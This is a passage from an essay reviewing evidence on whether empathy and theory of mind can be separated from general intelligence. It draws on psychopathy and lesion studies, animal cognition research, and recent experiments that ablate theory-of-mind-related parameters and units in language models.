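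Another 2013 experiment, *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking*, separates these two possibilities. Jean Decety and colleagues scanned 121 imprisoned men with low, intermediate or high psychopathy scores. Aftermath's *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025) explains that the men looked at pictures of people in pain and imagined it happening either to themselves or to somebody else. When highly psychopathic men imagined their own pain, they responded much as other people do. But when the men imagined another person's pain, those with higher Factor 1 scores had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion, so asking them to imagine it was apparently not enough to produce the usual response.

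Brain activity is also an uncertain guide to feeling. In another study, Decety's group found more activity in the insula when psychopathic offenders looked at others' pain. The researchers called this surprising because the insula has a well-documented role in empathy (Healio, 2013). The Psychonomic Society's *Watching your brain wince* describes a study in which people with more callous and manipulative traits responded less to others' pain, while impulsive and antisocial traits were associated with a stronger response. This may partly explain the inconsistent results, since two groups with the same total psychopathy score could have different mixes of these traits.

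These experiments support a distinction between the ability to empathize and the propensity to do so, but they don't settle which one psychopathic people lack. They also measure only affective empathy, and a man who fully shares the actor's pain when a scientist asks him to may still not care what happens to the actor.

### Taking another's view only when it is useful

The evidence on perspective-taking is easier to interpret because it comes from how people perform, not from brain scans. Drayton and colleagues tested prisoners on a computer task in which a cartoon man stands in a room with dots on the walls. If two dots are in front of the man and one is behind him, the participant sees three dots and the man sees two. On some trials the participant has to say how many dots the man can see, and on others how many are visible to the participant.

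Most people are slower and make more mistakes when the two numbers differ, whichever question they are answering. Their own view gets in the way when they answer for the man, which psychologists call egocentric interference. The man's view also gets in the way when they answer for themselves, although it's irrelevant. This altercentric interference suggests that they have worked out what he sees without meaning to.

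The study compared 22 psychopathic offenders with 28 non-psychopathic offenders. According to Medical Xpress (2018), the psychopathic offenders could answer accurately from the man's point of view when asked to. But Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths' Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* (2018) reports that they lacked the usual altercentric interference, and the size of this deficit was related to the number of assault charges against them. They apparently thought about the man's view only when they had a reason to.

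The task may not measure perspective-taking. The man's body points at one wall, and an arrow might draw attention to that wall just as well. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, a student project, was designed to distinguish these two explanations. If the man works like an arrow, the psychopathic offenders may simply be good at ignoring things that don't matter to the task. That would fit a theory, described in *Psychopathic and externalizing offenders display dissociable dysfunctions when responding to facial affect* (Baskin-Sommers and Newman, 2014), that psychopathy involves an early bottleneck in attention. According to this theory, people with the bottleneck who are pursuing a goal take in little information unrelated to it, whether or not that information concerns other people.

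Under either explanation, the ability to infer what others think and feel remains intact. The bottleneck would be a bigger problem for removing only a social tendency, because it would also affect thinking about things other than people.

### Damage that separates feeling from understanding

Studies of brain damage give some reason to think that emotional and cognitive empathy use different mechanisms. In 2009, Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, did badly on measures of cognitive empathy, while patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, on the outer side, did badly on measures of emotional empathy. This double dissociation makes it unlikely that feeling with someone is just a stronger form of understanding them.

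The emotional measures relied heavily on a questionnaire about how the patients usually react to other people, and frontal lobe damage can make people poor judges of themselves. The result also oversimplifies the cognitive side. *Autistic traits and positive psychotic experiences modulate the association of psychopathic tendencies* cites lesion studies in which patients with ventromedial damage had trouble understanding other people's emotions but could still follow their beliefs. G.T. was somewhat similar, in that she could follow every bluff and white lie but misjudged how embarrassed a shopper would be. Understanding what someone feels may therefore depend partly on mechanisms that aren't needed to understand what they believe.

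These patients lost abilities in adulthood. *Feeling, caring, knowing*, a 2010 study by Alice Jones and colleagues, compared four groups of boys: a small group of 21 with psychopathic tendencies, a group with autism, a group with conduct problems but no marked callousness, and a group with none of these difficulties. The boys said how much they would care about the results of an aggressive act, and did tasks that required them to work out what characters were thinking.

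The boys with psychopathic tendencies managed the thinking tasks but said they would care less about a victim's feelings, especially if they had hurt him on purpose to get something. The autistic boys had difficulty with the thinking tasks but showed ordinary levels of caring. *Dissecting empathy* reports a similar split among adults in the general population. Those with more psychopathic traits tended to have weaker emotional responses to others, while those with more autistic traits tended to be worse at perspective-taking.

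A boy who wants to look tough may say he doesn't care when he does, so his answers about caring are weaker evidence than his answers about what a character thinks. The boys with psychopathic tendencies also said they would care less about their own feelings, and they reported less fear than other boys. They may have lacked strong emotion in general, and so had less to share when someone else was frightened.

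### Alexithymia

Similarly, some autistic people may appear to lack affective empathy because they have alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. Someone with alexithymia may notice that her heart is racing without knowing whether she is angry, afraid or excited. About half of autistic people seem to have marked alexithymia, compared with about one in twenty other people, but it is not part of the definition of autism.

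The psychologist Geoffrey Bird and his colleagues have argued that reduced affective empathy in autistic people is due to alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, rather than to autism itself. In 2010 they scanned autistic and non-autistic adults while someone close to them received painful electric shocks. The insula responded less to the other person's pain in participants with more alexithymia. After accounting for alexithymia, the researchers found no difference in this response between autistic and non-autistic participants.

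If they are right, earlier studies that found low affective empathy in autism may have recruited many alexithymic people. But this isn't a direct measure of feeling either, because the insula is also where Decety's group found its surprising result. A second possible explanation comes from data on autism that Gillespie and colleagues summarised in a letter, which Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014) answer in *Reply*. The data suggest that autistic people's brains, like those of the offenders in Groningen, can respond fairly normally to others' experiences, but only when the instructions encourage it.

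*Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* examines alexithymia as a possible link between psychopathic traits and low empathy. If it is a link, some of what looks like indifference to other people is a poor grasp of one's own emotions, and removing either empathy or that grasp would tend to disturb the other. This would connect two kinds of emotional understanding, but it would not connect empathy to performance on matrix puzzles.

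### What else is lost

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, thought psychopaths tended to be intelligent. Larger samples show a slight deficit instead. A 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence, which is small enough that poor schooling or impulsive answers could easily produce it. The traits again differ on executive functions. Campos and colleagues cite research in which bold, fearless people do better than average. *Mapping the Association of Global Executive Functioning Onto Diverse Measures*, by Baskin-Sommers, Brazil and colleagues, likewise treats psychopathy as several traits that may relate to executive functions in different ways.

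Psychopathy can impair learning from punishment. In a 1986 experiment by Joseph Newman and David Kosson, offenders saw a series of numbers and had to find out by trial and error which ones to respond to. Responding to some numbers won money, and responding to others lost it. Psychopathic offenders kept responding to the losing numbers more often than other offenders did. But when there was nothing to win and only losses to avoid, they learned as well as the others.

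Everyone was playing for money, and the psychopathic offenders evidently minded losing it in the second version, so different aims can't easily explain their poor learning. The attention bottleneck could explain it, because they took too little notice of losses while they were chasing a reward. If so, the poor learning does not result from a lack of empathy. The bottleneck could cause both, and a designer who left empathy out of a machine would have no reason to build in the bottleneck.

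Some kinds of learning might depend on empathy itself. James Blair, who also studied B.M., has proposed that children learn not to hurt people partly because they find other people's distress unpleasant. A child who pushes another off a swing hears him cry and immediately feels bad. A child without affective empathy doesn't, so he has to learn the rule from adults, or from what happens when they catch him. If Blair is right, removing affective empathy would impair learning, but mainly learning about which actions harm others.

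Everyday decisions may suffer more than test scores. According to Healio, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex help people estimate consequences and use emotional learning in their decisions. Studies of psychopathy have found unusual activity in both. Severe damage to this area can seriously disrupt a person's life without lowering their IQ. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, known as E.V.R., who kept a very high IQ after surgery for a tumour there, but then went bankrupt in a business venture and could take hours to choose a restaurant. An agent like him would do very well on matrix puzzles but poorly at reaching its goals across many environments. However, the tumour and surgery damaged much more than his empathy.

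A lot of psychopathic behaviour isn't a failure of this kind. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes evidence that psychopathic people may recognise that something is wrong and do it regardless. A man who cheats his business partner and retires on the money has achieved his goal. The orthogonality thesis allows for such an agent, although Pearce would say he has not fully understood what he did to his partner. To show that his intelligence is impaired, one would have to show that he fails by his own standards, for example because he cheated a partner he was going to need next month without considering how she would react.

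Drayton's results suggest how that could happen. Someone who takes another person's view only when a goal calls for it first has to notice that the goal calls for it. The engineering agent with the absent colleague might be able to work out that she hasn't seen Monday's drawings, and still let her build the pier in the wrong place because it never considered whether she had seen them. Unprompted mindreading catches problems like this, but it can also be distracting. In the dot task, the man's view distracted participants whenever they had to answer from their own, and the psychopathic offenders benefited from not taking his view automatically.

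Most of this evidence comes from people in prison, which probably makes the disadvantages look larger than they are. Campos and colleagues note that researchers developed the standard psychopathy checklist by studying criminals and dropped several signs of good adjustment from it. Psychopathic people whose plans succeed are less likely to be arrested, and so less likely to take part in these studies.

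## Intelligence in animals with less social cognition

People with a weak theory of mind usually get help from others who have a normal one, but most animals don't. If some animals solve problems well while understanding little about other minds, general intelligence can probably arise without much social cognition. Many biologists, however, have argued that some animals became intelligent because they had to deal with one another.

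### The social intelligence hypothesis

Alison Jolly, who studied lemurs in Madagascar, proposed a version of this idea in 1966. Her lemurs lived in groups much like those of monkeys but were far worse than monkeys at handling unfamiliar objects, so she suspected that social life came before intelligence in primate evolution. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that finding food doesn't seem to demand as much intelligence as apes show in laboratories, but living with other apes might. Rivals, unlike fig trees, change their behavior when they see an ape coming. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's 1988 collection *Machiavellian Intelligence* made the hypothesis famous, emphasizing deception and shifting alliances.

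If the hypothesis is right, species with complicated social lives should have larger brains and solve problems better than solitary species. Primates that live in larger groups tend to have more neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of its complex processing. But in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik note that brain size is also linked to feeding habits, and is larger in species that get food in ways such as digging it up or cracking it open. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did.

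Brain size also doesn't show which abilities the extra tissue supports. Social life might have favoured a general intelligence that works just as well on tools, or only a set of social skills. To find out which, researchers have to test the same animals on both social and non-social problems.

### The same tests for apes and children

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested physical and social skills in 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each did 16 tasks over several days. In the physical tasks, they had to track food as its hiding place moved, judge which of two amounts was larger, or use a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution, understand or produce gestures, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person had tried and failed to do.

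Herrmann and colleagues expected the children to be ahead mainly on the social tasks. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount on both kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
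| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The chimpanzees matched the children on physical problems but scored about half as well on social ones, which suggests that an animal can have one ability without much of the other. The chimpanzees also beat the children at following food after its container changed places (70% to 57%) and at using the stick (74% to 23%). This crossover counts against a resource artefact, in which the social tasks were just harder. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs are worse than chimpanzees at physical tasks and better at social ones. They also found that, within each species, individuals who were better at holding back a response did better on the physical tasks but not on the social ones.

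These averages depend heavily on a few trials, though. Social learning had only three trials, but it accounts for about two thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the average gap shrinks from 38 points to 20. The equal scores on causality depend on the stick task, which was a single trial. Without that task, the children score about 80% on causality and the chimpanzees 63%. This puts the children about five points ahead on physical tasks overall, but their lead on social tasks is still much larger.

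Guessing also hides differences. An animal could succeed by chance on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. On a task that involved using noise to find a hidden reward, children scored 85% and chimpanzees 61%. If the task had two options, those scores would mean that the children knew the answer about 70% of the time and the chimpanzees only 22%, with both guessing the rest of the time.

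Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected in 2008 that the children had a tester of their own species and a parent in the room, whereas the apes faced a member of another species through a barrier. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, reporting that earlier studies with the same social tasks gave no sign that the tester's species, human or ape, matters. The children were also shyer than the apes with new people and objects, and an animal's boldness didn't predict its social score. Nervousness is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a relaxed ape could still find human gestures hard to read.

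Herrmann and colleagues themselves raise a more interesting objection. The children did better on three of the four causality tasks, all except the one with the stick. Perhaps humans have a special talent for working out hidden causes, whether the cause is food rattling in a cup or a belief in someone's head. If so, social and physical reasoning share a mechanism, much as they do on the view that a good learner discovers minds as hidden variables, and removing it would damage both. Separating these possibilities would require harder causal problems with no people in them, since Seed and Tomasello (2010) describe broad agreement that primates perceive the same basic world of objects in space, but more dispute over how well they understand causes.

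The children's age also matters, because at two and a half they had years of development ahead of them, while the chimpanzees averaged ten years old. Herrmann and colleagues think that children use their social skills to acquire language, mathematics and most of the other abilities that set human adults apart, and that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of these. Their results support the view that the two kinds of ability are separable in toddlers, but on their theory a human who never had the social skills would not become an intelligent adult.

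### Tracking knowledge without tracking beliefs

The theory-of-mind tasks in the battery covered only gaze and intentions, so the apes' low scores on them don't mean that apes understand nothing about other minds. Even monkeys seem to keep track of some of what others know.

Phillips and Norby's *Factive Theory of Mind* describes a 2006 experiment in which Laurie Santos and colleagues gave free-ranging rhesus monkeys in Puerto Rico a chance to steal a grape. A man put grapes in two clear boxes with bells on their lids. The bells on one box had no ringers, and the monkey could hear which box was noisy as the man handled them. When he put his head between his knees, 12 of the 14 monkeys that tried to steal went for the silent box. When he watched them, 11 of 16 went for the noisy one.

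If monkeys choose at random, a split as uneven as 11 to 5 turns up about one time in five, so this result is weak evidence for the reversed preference that Phillips and Norby describe. It is safer to conclude that the monkeys stopped caring about the noise once the man could see them, which still suggests they were sensitive to what he would notice. A rule such as "be quiet near someone who isn't looking" would also produce this result, though the monkeys would have had to apply it to an unfamiliar box with bells on it.

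None of this requires an understanding of false beliefs. In 2011 Santos's group showed rhesus monkeys a person who had seen where an object was hidden. The monkeys looked longer when she reached for the wrong place, as if they were surprised. But if the object had moved without her seeing it, they seemed to have no expectation about where she would reach. They apparently recognized whether she knew where the object was, but didn't work out where she thought it was when she was wrong.

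Phillips and Norby argue that an animal should count as having theory of mind if it knows where the food is and realises that a rival doesn't, because it is already keeping its own view of the world separate from the rival's. They think the false-belief test is the wrong threshold for theory of mind.

Butterfill and Apperly describe how an animal could do this with a minimal theory of mind, which uses something simpler than beliefs. In their theory, an agent "encounters" an object when the object is roughly within view, and "registers" the object at the place where the agent last encountered it. They build the theory in four steps.

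| What the animal understands | What it can predict about a rival |
|---|---|
| Movements aim at outcomes | The rival is trying to get the food |
| Nobody can act on an object they haven't encountered | A rival who never saw the food won't go for it |
| To succeed, one has to register the object in its real place | A rival who missed the food being moved won't get it |
| Agents act as if the object were where they register it | That rival will go to the old place |

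The third step is enough to explain an experiment by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello. A low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one could both see experimenters hide food. Sometimes the experimenters then blocked the dominant's view and moved the food. When they did, the low-ranking chimpanzee went for it more often than when the dominant had seen the move. It only had to expect its rival to fail, not predict where the rival would look. Similarly, an engineering agent that had only the first three steps would expect its absent colleague to get the pier wrong, but it couldn't predict where she would put it.

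Apes may also manage the fourth step. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watching films of a person searching for an object. The apes tended to look first at the place where the person wrongly thought the object was. Where an animal looks is weaker evidence than what it chooses, and even the fourth step does not amount to representing beliefs.

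The limits of a minimal theory of mind are clearest when someone is wrong about identity. Suppose a guard sees a masked man go behind the stage, then meets the same man, unmasked, at the front door. The guard doesn't realize they are the same person, so he keeps searching backstage. An animal with only a minimal theory of mind would register the man at the door but couldn't make sense of the search, because it can't represent that the guard thinks of one man as two. Butterfill and Apperly suggest using such cases to test whether an animal or infant really represents beliefs.

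"Removing theory of mind" could therefore mean removing anything from the recognition of goals up to the understanding of mistaken identity. An agent that lost only the most advanced of these abilities could still hide food from a thief. Scrub-jays do this, and they move food that a competitor has watched them store. In one experiment, only jays that had stolen food themselves moved their stores, perhaps because stealing had taught them what thieves do.

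### Octopuses and other loners

Animals that live alone are a better test of whether intelligence has to come from social life. Most octopuses avoid one another except to mate. They live short lives and grow up without parents, so they have almost no chance to learn from others. Yet they have some of the largest brains of any invertebrate, can tell individual people apart, appear to play, and sometimes carry coconut shells to use as shelters. The social intelligence hypothesis doesn't explain why such an animal would need to be clever.

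But nobody knows how general an octopus's intelligence is. Most of the evidence comes from striking behaviour in a few species and from experiments that tested one skill at a time. To measure general ability, researchers would have to give many octopuses a varied set of problems. Clever-looking behaviour can be rigid. Burkart and colleagues give the example of digging wasps, which measure a hole before putting a larva and its food inside, but have to restart the whole routine if they are interrupted.

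Solitary animals also need to predict others. An octopus has to catch crabs and avoid fish, and both react to what it does. It might manage this with the first two steps of a minimal theory of mind, or with none of them. So octopuses are evidence against the claim that intelligence always evolves from life in groups, but they can't show that intelligence works without any social cognition.

Evidence from mammals is a little firmer. In 2016 Sarah Benson-Amram, Kay Holekamp and colleagues gave zoo carnivores from 39 species a latched metal box with food inside. Bears, which mostly live alone, opened it most often. Success was associated with a larger brain relative to body size, but not with living in larger groups. One box is a narrow test of intelligence, and strength or persistence may have helped the bears.

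Orangutans only partly fit the social hypothesis. They spend much more time alone than chimpanzees do, and in the Herrmann battery they did worse on physical tasks, even after the researchers adjusted for age. But they did no worse on social tasks, where one would most expect a solitary life to make a difference.

### General intelligence in mice and monkeys

The best evidence that animals have anything like *g* comes from mice. Burkart and colleagues review many studies in which mice that learned one task quickly also tended to learn others quickly. A common factor typically explained 30% to 40% of the differences in their performance, about as much as in people. The usual tasks involve mazes, smells and avoiding unpleasant events, not other mice. Mice with higher scores on this factor were also better at reasoning by exclusion, and training their working memory raised their scores. Researchers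 can therefore measure a fairly broad ability in an animal without testing its social cognition, although mice are social animals and presumably have some.

Studies disagree about whether chimpanzees have a general intelligence factor, or *g*. Herrmann's group reanalysed its data in 2010 and found no *g*. Social tasks formed a separate cluster in the children, but some clustered with physical tasks in the chimpanzees. William Hopkins and colleagues gave a similar battery to 99 other chimpanzees and found a general factor, to which social tasks contributed. Burkart and colleagues point out that Herrmann's group sorted the tasks into domains in advance, while Hopkins's group derived the pattern from the scores. Both samples are small by the standards of human intelligence research. If Hopkins is right, social and physical skill are harder to separate within chimpanzees than the comparison with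 children suggests.

Comparisons between species also give mixed evidence on whether social and other cognitive abilities go together. Across 62 primate species, those with more reports of tool use and innovation also had more reports of social learning and deception, and a single factor explained 65% of the variation. These counts come from published observations, so they partly reflect which behaviours people looked for. Hyenas, however, rival large monkeys and apes in social skills without showing similar ability in other areas. Marmosets and tamarins do better on social tasks than their close relatives, capuchins and squirrel monkeys, but worse on physical ones.

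Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object to drawing conclusions about how minds work from such factors. They regard general intelligence as a statistical abstraction, not a trait of the animal. Mice could differ on a common factor because some are healthier, even if each task used a separate mechanism. Burkart and colleagues have a partial answer, since researchers have tested whether fear, fitness and sensory ability explain the factor in mice, and they don't. Few such checks exist for primates.

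Burkart and colleagues favour a social explanation of how general intelligence evolved. Brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to grow, so a larger brain has to bring benefits that outweigh these demands. It does so more reliably if young animals can learn useful skills from adults instead of discovering everything alone. This would explain why social learning and general ability tend to go together across primates, but not why octopuses are intelligent.

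Even if a species' intelligence evolved through social life, its members need not use social cognition whenever they solve a problem. A chimpanzee that learned to use a stick by watching its mother can still use it when she is gone. It depends on her more while it is growing up, because without her it might never have picked up the stick. Young orangutans, for example, are very wary of things they haven't seen their mother or another familiar orangutan handle. But to learn from her in this way, they only have to notice what she touches and eats, and don't need to know what she believes.

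## Attempts to change social cognition in language models

Researchers can come close to removing theory of mind from a language model, testing the model, and then restoring the ability, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of mostly human text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the model can change some of these parameters, or switch off parts of the model while it runs, and then give the altered and original versions the same tests. This avoids two problems with studying patients, because the researcher knows exactly what changed and has scores from before the damage.

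### What there is to remove

Theory of mind can be removed from a language model only if the model has it. Michal Kosinski and others have reported that models pass many false-belief tests, but in 2023 Tomer Ullman found that trivial changes to the stories could make them fail. Models learn from text that contains many stories like Sally and Anne's, so a model might answer correctly by recognising the plot.

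Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o has a theory of mind. They argued that a theory of mind should combine beliefs, desires and effort sensibly, work the same way in different settings, and produce guesses about what people think that fit its predictions of what they do.

In the first setting, a man named Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o was told what Jason likes and what he believes is in each container, and had to predict which one he would open. Over all 243 combinations, its answers agreed best with rules that account for Jason's beliefs, his desires and the distance, and less well with versions that leave something out. This result is less impressive because always answering "the box" would match the full rules 85%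 of the time, but GPT-4o also got right some of the cases in which Jason should walk to the basket.

The second setting replaced the containers with two films at a festival, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and replaced the fruit with action and romance. If GPT-4o used the same theory in both settings, its predictions in the two should correlate almost perfectly, but the correlation was only 0.48. When it had to infer beliefs and desires from someone's actions, its answers about beliefs were fairly similar in the two settings (0.78), but its answers about desires were barely similar (0.18).

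The two settings are not quite equivalent, though. Jason can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but someone who hates romance can't watch only the action in an action romance. A wait of an hour and a half is much worse than a walk of 50 steps. People, too, might answer differently in the two settings, and the comparison was with rules rather than people's answers.

The last test avoids this problem because it stays within one setting. Muchovej and colleagues had GPT-4o infer what someone believed or wanted from what they did, then found that it often failed to predict the same action for a person with those beliefs and desires. They also worked backwards from its predictions with the kind of calculation used in inverse planning, and the results did not match its direct answers about what people think. GPT-4o apparently did not use a single model of minds both to infer mental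 states and to predict actions.

Another worry is that a model may predict people well but not act on its predictions. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to predict what others will do "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them "functional" theory of mind. In the study, language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so always winning would average 1 point a round and choosing at random would average 0. The table shows how far the players fell short of perfect play, and how far they would have fallen short if they had acted on their predictions.

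| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |

Llama 2 70B predicted its opponent's move nearly every time but still played about as well as a random player. This is a bit like the psychopathic offenders who could say what the cartoon man saw but didn't take his view unless they had to. The model did fail to use an ability it had, but the game is a poor test of theory of mind, because the best player was a program that tallies the opponent's moves and doesn't model minds at all. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they care about whether a system adapts to others, not how.

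All of these models are old. Muchovej's group ran its tests in November 2024 on a version of GPT-4o from that May, and Llama 2 came out in 2023. Riemer's group found that the newer Llama 3 did better. These results don't show how well the far more capable models released since then would do. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to fail in similar ways because such models have trouble recovering causes from statistical patterns, but they tested only one model and name this as a limitation.

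The dispute affects what a removal experiment can show. If a model passes false-belief tests by using shortcuts, a researcher who lowers its score has removed some of those shortcuts, which may have little in common with how people work out what Sally believes.

### Changing one parameter in a hundred thousand

The most striking removal so far changed between 0.0002% and 0.005% of the parameters, depending on the model. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each parameter mattered for answering questions about theory-of-mind stories. They selected the most sensitive parameters, excluded any that also mattered a lot for predicting ordinary web text, and replaced each remaining one with an average value from the same part of the model. In Llama 3 8B, they changed at most about 240,000 of 8 billion parameters.

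The test stories came from Kosinski's work, and Wu's group wrote similar ones to find the sensitive parameters. In one of these, James leaves his keys in a drawer, and his wife Linda moves them to a cabinet while he is out for a run. The model has to complete a sentence about where he will look. In other versions James has no false belief, because he saw Linda move the keys, she phoned to tell him, or she left them where they were. Another set of stories involves a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate".

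Wu and colleagues report that theory-of-mind scores fell substantially while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, changed only slightly. Their published scores give a more mixed picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the change, averaged here over the two kinds of story.

| Model | False-belief stories | Stories with no false belief | Perplexity |
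|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57 → 26 | 63 → 57 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 → 53 | 62 → 50 | 6.25 → 6.44 |
| Qwen2 7B | 39 → 39 | 73 → 51 | 7.14 → 7.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 → 19 | 73 → 52 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 67 → 68 | 60 → 62 | 7.77 → 7.67 |
| Average of the 14 models other than Jamba | 41 → 32 | 63 → 50 | about 10% higher |

Llama 3 8B seems to have lost false-belief reasoning fairly selectively, though its perplexity rose by a fifth. The other models mostly don't show such a selective loss, and four of them improved on false-belief stories about mislabelled containers. On average, scores fell by about a fifth both on stories where someone has a false belief and on stories where nobody does. An agent that doesn't understand that beliefs can be false should still do well on the second kind, because it only has to say where the object is. The models got worse at these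 stories too, so they must have lost something more basic than the idea of a false belief.

Some of the models had little understanding to lose. Before any change, Llama 3 8B scored 48% on the test stories in which someone like James doesn't know about the move, but only 23.5% on those in which the person sees it. A model that understood why James would look in the drawer would also understand why he wouldn't look there after seeing Linda empty it. Llama 3 8B may have tended to name the original place, which is the right answer when the belief is false.

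The results also overstate the effect somewhat, because the researchers tried a range of settings for how many parameters to change and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind scores most. Changing the same number of parameters at random did almost nothing, but this is a weak comparison, since most parameters hardly matter individually. A better comparison would be changing parameters that matter for some task that doesn't involve people.

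In the most useful part of the study, Wu's group worked out what the sensitive parameters do. Most of the models mark word order with rotary position embedding, which rotates each word's internal representation by an angle that depends on the word's place in the text. The difference between two angles shows how far apart the words are. The sensitive parameters were concentrated in the parts of the model where this position information has its strongest effect. Changing them disrupted attention, the process that determines which earlier words the model uses. In one example, attention shifted from words such as "the" and "of" to commas.

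The altered models had trouble tracking their position in a text. They were worse than the originals at repeating passages word for word, especially long ones. This could easily explain their mistakes on the test stories, because to say where James thinks his keys are, a model has to track whether Linda moved them before or after he left.

Most of the altered models also did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics and the study's closest thing to a test of general ability. Scores fell most in business ethics, moral scenarios and logical fallacies. Scores on general facts and school mathematics fell less, and some rose. Wu and colleagues think the subjects with the largest drops are the ones closest to theory of mind. That is plausible for ethics, but less so for logical fallacies, which may just involve keeping track of a longer argument.

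Jamba, which doesn't use rotary position embedding, is the exception in the table because no setting lowered its theory-of-mind scores. One model isn't enough to be conclusive, but this is the result one would expect if the method finds what models use to track position rather than stored social knowledge. Some of the patients with temporo-parietal damage may also have had a deficit that wasn't specifically social, since they failed the false-photograph task as well as the false-belief task.

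### Looking for units that handle beliefs

Researchers can also study a model's activity, rather than its parameters, to find which parts respond when it reads about beliefs. Neuroscientists find the brain regions involved in theory of mind by scanning people while they read false-belief and false-photograph stories, then looking for regions that respond more to the false-belief stories. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, did the same with language models. They used ten stories of each kind and recorded the activity of the model's units, the individual numbers that one layer passes to the next.

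They then set to zero the 1% of units that responded most strongly to beliefs. For comparison, they did the same to the units that responded least and to randomly chosen units. They also looked for units that responded more to hard sums than to easy ones. The study covered 16 models. Five worked with images as well as text, and the researchers gave these only mathematical tests. They gave the other 11 three tests of false-belief reasoning, based on short stories, longer stories and conversations.

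Switching off the units that responded to false beliefs did no more harm to theory of mind than switching off the other units. On all three tests, switching off the units that responded to hard sums did more damage.

This seems to favour the view that theory of mind depends on general intelligence. In people, the brain regions that respond to hard arithmetic also respond to many other demanding tasks, including logic puzzles and memory tests. If language models have similar components, switching them off would harm reasoning about Sally along with performance on other demanding tasks.

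But the method didn't work for mathematics either. Scores on mathematical problems fell more when Jamaa and colleagues switched off the units that responded least to hard sums than when they switched off those that responded most. If the method can't find the units a model needs for mathematics, its failure to find any for theory of mind doesn't show that there are none. Jamaa and colleagues suspect that their stories and sums were too few and too narrow. They also looked only at the output of each layer, and whatever handles beliefs may lie in the calculations within the layers.

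Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, repeated the search with 1,400 new stories and questions, which they generated with GPT-5 from materials that had worked in brain-imaging studies. They mainly wanted to know whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatic reasoning, working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. For example, someone who says "Great, we'll be early" in a traffic jam means that they expect to be late.

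Across 48 models, those that did well on theory of mind also tended to do well on pragmatics (r = 0.68). Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than two tests of general language ability did. Larger models did better at both, so general ability may explain part of the correlation, although model size does not explain all of it.

The researchers then switched off units in 20 of the models. They chose the units in eight ways, based on false beliefs, irony and deceit, moral decisions, economic games and combinations of these. Averaged over all eight, switching off the chosen units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than switching off the least responsive units did.

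However, switching off the chosen units did only slightly more damage than switching off the least responsive ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues' estimates imply that a model starting at 70% correct on theory of mind would fall to about 64.5% without the chosen units and to about 66% without the least responsive ones. Most of the damage therefore occurred regardless of which units were switched off. The researchers also found no clear evidence that the chosen units mattered more for pragmatics than for ordinary language.

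One effect was much larger than the averages. Some of the stories were about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money with a second player. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro, and Ben turns it down. The question used to pick out social units was what Ben believes about Nora. The comparison question, about the same story, was how much money Ben ends up with.

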